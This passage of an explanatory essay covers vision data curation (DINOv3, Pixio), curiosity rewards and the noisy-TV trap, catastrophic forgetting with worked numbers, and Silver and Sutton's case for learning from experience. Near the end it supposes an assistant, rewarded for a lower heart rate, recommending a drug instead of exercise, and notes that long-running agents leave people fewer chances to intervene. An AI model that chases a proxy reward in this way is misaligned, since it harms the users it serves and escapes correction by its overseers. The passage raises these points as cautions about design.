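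*DINOv2* (2023) dealt with this by using existing datasets as seeds. Software computed a representation of every image, then searched 1.2 billion web images for those closest to each seed image, typically taking the nearest four. The resulting training set had 142 million images. The search used no labels, but one of the seed datasets was ImageNet, which people had assembled class by class. If a seed set had many pictures of mushrooms, the search would add more pictures of mushrooms to the training set.

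For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They grouped the images with k-means at five levels, from 200 million small clusters up to 25,000 large ones, and then sampled evenly across the clusters. If a pool contained 900 selfies, 90 cars and 10 mushrooms, a random sample of 30 would contain about 27 selfies and probably no mushrooms, while a balanced sample would contain 10 of each. The team combined this method with seed retrieval and some ready-made datasets, and compared the mixture with simpler choices of data in shortened training runs. The table gives the scores in percent.

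| Training data | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet, linear readout | ObjectNet | iNaturalist | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Seed retrieval only | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Training on the full mixture beat training on the raw pool by 17 points at identifying species (iNaturalist) and by 23 at finding pictures of the same landmark, but by less than 3 at recognising everyday objects with a readout. Curation seems to matter most for fine distinctions between things that people rarely photograph. Seed retrieval raised the nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet by 4 points, while clustering lowered it slightly, so part of the benefit of seeds probably comes from engineers knowing in advance what the tests will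 look like.

Lao regards such choices as human supervision that enters without labels, and shows that the training method can depend on them. DINO models become more accurate on ImageNet as engineers add pictures centred on one object, but less accurate when they add more general scenes. DINO trains a model to match two crops of the same picture, which makes sense if both show the same dog, but in a street scene one crop may show a bicycle and the other a shop window. Some regularities in the pictures were not deliberate. In a web search for "cup", Lao found that most of the handles pointed to the right.

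The harm from bad data can also take a long time to appear. Assran and colleagues trained one version of V-JEPA 2 on curated video and another on a mixture that included a large uncurated collection. The two did about equally well for the first 180,000 steps. After that, the second version got worse, so a team that stopped training before then would have concluded that curation made no difference.

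Engineers can also use a model to do some of the selecting. Yang and colleagues argue that DINOv2 and DINOv3 rely too heavily on benchmark images, some of which appear in training up to 100 times as often as others, and that this could make the models fragile in unfamiliar situations. For Pixio, they first trained a model on 2 billion raw web images and measured its reconstruction loss on each. They then kept an image if its loss was at least as large as a random number between 0 and 1. An image with a loss of 0.8 therefore had an 80% chance of being kept, compared with 20% for an image with a loss of 0.2.

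This selection, together with a filter that removed pages of text, raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 54.2% to 59.5% and cut the typical error in estimating indoor distances from 0.351 to 0.321 metres. Yang and colleagues needed the filter because pages of text are hard to reconstruct, so selecting images by the model's loss would have favoured them. However, the model was less accurate than DINOv2 in one test of depth in driving scenes, which they attribute to the million or more street photographs in DINOv2's training data.

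Engineers still use seeds. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a model whose engineers selected 161 million images from about 2 billion on the web, choosing five-sixths of the 161 million by retrieval. A curation method that works for everyday photographs may not work for medical images. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (2025) reports that automatic clustering of 350 million small images of tissue gave no consistent benefit over uncurated data. Clustering helped only after the researchers also controlled the mix of images within each training batch.

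### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent that acts can collect its own data, but it needs some reason to go to one place instead of another. Infants tend to lose interest in things that are too simple or too complex to learn from. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a simpler rule for machines, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that its world model predicts badly:

reward = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖

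As the model learns about a place, its error there falls and the agent moves on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested a version of this rule in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, without rewarding the agents for playing well. They measured prediction error in learned or random features, because predicting raw pixels worked badly. With learned features, the curious agents scored higher than agents that acted at random in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

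Success in a game is not strong evidence that curiosity would work elsewhere. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers deliberately reward players for finding new things. The team therefore put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could use this action to get a prediction error at any time, and it learned to reach the maze's goal far more slowly.

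Random noise traps this kind of curiosity because the error never goes away. If a pixel is black or white with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. For a screen of 200 such pixels, the distance between prediction and observation is

√(200 × 0.25) = 7.07

A place with a fixed pattern starts with a similar error, but the error shrinks as the model learns the pattern. Noise therefore becomes more attractive by comparison as the model improves at everything else.

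Schmidhuber's second proposal, also from 1991, was to reward progress, meaning the drop in error after the model trains on what it has just observed. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared both rules with a new one in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells showed a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The new rule uses a second network, the critic, which learns how much error remains in each cell after training. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate. In a fixed-pattern cell with an error of 3 and an estimate of 0.5, the reward is 2.5. In a random-pattern cell, the error and the estimate are both close to 7.07, so the reward is close to zero.

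The table shows how badly the world model predicted the learnable cells after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent sought | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| High prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Progress after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

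The agent that sought high error learned essentially nothing, since always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 7.07. Rewarding progress worked much better but still did worse than random movement, because a single update gives a very unreliable measure of progress. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps, long before the world model had learned the patterns, because it is easier to learn that something is unpredictable than to learn to predict everything else.

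Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this grid, which separates noise from structure unusually cleanly. A real street mixes the two, with predictable cars passing under unpredictable leaves. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also uses learning progress as a reward, citing evidence that people monitor their own progress when they explore. It describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

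Giving an agent a goal makes it somewhat less prone to distraction by noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared agents in a four-room maze with a random signal in one room. An agent rewarded for novelty spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent trained to reach a place the researchers had chosen. The noise reduced the novelty-seeking agent's success rate by about 11% and the other agent's by about 8%.

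### Why new training erases old skills

An agent that keeps exploring also has to retain what it has learned. Gradient descent does nothing to ensure this, because each step lowers the loss only on the current data.

Take the model with two weights from the section on gradient descent, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose images from a hospital's old scanner have inputs (2, 1) and a target of 1, and the model has learned the weights 0.4 and 0.2. It predicts 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, which is correct. The hospital then buys a new scanner, whose images have inputs (1, 2) and a target of 2. For these, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, an error of −1.2.

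With a step size of 0.1, one step on the new images changes the weights to 0.52 and 0.44. The prediction for the new scanner improves from 0.8 to 1.4, but the prediction for the old scanner rises from 1 to 1.48. If training continues until the new scanner's prediction is correct, the weights reach 0.64 and 0.68, and the old scanner's prediction rises to 1.96, almost twice what it should be. Weights of 0 and 1 would give the right answer for both scanners, but nothing in the new images favours those weights over others that fit the new scanner.

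The damage depends on how much the inputs overlap. In this model, each step changes the old prediction by

−η × (new error) × (x_old · x_new)

The last factor multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds the results, which here gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. If the sum were 0, the old skill would not be harmed. In a deep network, different tasks share most of the weights, so some interference is almost unavoidable. When the tasks require similar weight changes, the overlap helps instead, which is one reason the Zero-shot World Model could learn from one child's recordings in order of age.

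The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples with new ones. In the two-scanner example, training on both images together brings both errors below 0.08 within 20 steps. But replay requires storing the old data, which a hospital may not be allowed to do, and continuing to train on it takes extra computation.

Another remedy is to discourage changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method that Dupoux and colleagues list among the fragments of System M, adds a penalty to the loss:

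(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

F measures how strongly each weight affected the old predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, F is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. With a weak penalty, the new prediction still becomes correct, and the error on the old scanner is 0.71, compared with 0.96 without the penalty. The penalty helps only modestly because it treats each weight separately, while the solution requires lowering one weight and raising the other together.

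A stricter method allows only weight changes that don't alter the old predictions. Here that means lowering the first weight by 1 for every 2 added to the second, which leads directly to 0 and 1. With only two weights, though, no such change would be left for a third scanner. Large networks have far more weights, but also far more predictions to preserve.

Recent vision models use related remedies. DINOv3's Gram anchoring and the method in *Human-JEPA* both tie a network to an earlier version of itself. Assran and colleagues instead froze V-JEPA 2's encoder before training a predictor for the robot arm. Freezing protects what the encoder has learned but also prevents it from learning anything about robots.

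Each of these remedies dealt with one known weakness or one change of data, and engineers chose what to protect. A machine that learned for years would have to make that choice repeatedly, before it was clear which old skills it would need again.

### Learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that current systems are limited mainly by their reliance on human knowledge. In this view, a system trained to imitate people or to please human judges can't discover a strategy that the judges fail to appreciate. For example, a system trained on the best human reasoning of 300 years ago might explain physics with Newton's laws, but it would need experiments to get further.

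They want agents to learn over months or years from a continuous stream of experience, with rewards that come from the consequences of their actions. A person who eats a cake can report such a consequence, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe is predicting that the cake will taste good. A fitness assistant could use changes in heart rate and sleep as rewards, and the user's occasional feedback could adjust how much each one counts.

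Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. Later developments partly support their view. Reinforcement learning with checkable results is now a standard stage in training language models, but it comes after pretraining on enormous amounts of human text, so its success doesn't show that experience could replace that text.

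Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because software can check a proof quickly and reliably. In breast screening, an agent that learned only from confirmed outcomes would wait years to find out whether many of its decisions were right, and it would learn little about the women it never sent for a biopsy. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world experience takes time, and suggest that this could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

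People would still choose which consequences an agent is rewarded for. An assistant rewarded for a lower resting heart rate might recommend a drug instead of exercise. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct many such mistakes, but warn that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Dupoux and colleagues have a similar worry about internal rewards such as curiosity, because animals' internal rewards can lead to addiction when the environment changes. The agent stuck in front of a television has a mild version of the same problem.

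### Adapting without changing the parameters

Long contexts, memory tools and training pipelines run by AI may already do much of what these proposals are meant to do. A language model can use anything in its context, the text it processes before responding. Suppose an agent that helps radiologists finds that one scanner leaves a bright line at the edge of every image. It can record this in a file and read the file before its next case. The model's parameters stay the same, so the new fact can't overwrite an old skill, and a person can read and correct the file.

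Whether this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. Silver and Sutton explicitly include adaptation within the context, as long as it comes from feedback. Dupoux and colleagues mention retrieval from memory and training during use, but call them "minor variations over an overall rigid system" compared with a child learning an entire language.

The limited size of the context is one reason to think they have a point. The words a child hears by age five come to about 75 million tokens, at the ratio LeCun's figures imply. A context of a million tokens would hold little more than 1% of them. An agent can search its files for the rest, but it has to know what to look for. Some skills are also hard to put into notes, such as the ability to tell individual monkeys apart, which some nine-month-olds had learned.

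Pipelines run by AI avoid this limit because they do change parameters. Dupoux and colleagues write that scientists, engineers and students currently play the part of System M, but that is becoming less true. Much of the work of preparing data and running training experiments is the kind of long engineering task that models such as Claude Fable 5.2 can now take on. Models already did part of the selection for DINOv3. A person would need more than 500 years to look at 17 billion images for one second each, so the team used DINOv2's representations to sort them.

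An agent that prepares data and trains a better model has automated the engineer's job, although the model that gains the new skill may not be the one that had the experience. This often makes no difference. A hospital would hardly care whether its software learned about a new scanner by itself or received an overnight update from a team of agents. It matters more for a robot that has to deal with an unfamiliar door now and can't wait for an update. A team of agents also still needs a measure of success to tell which of two models is better.
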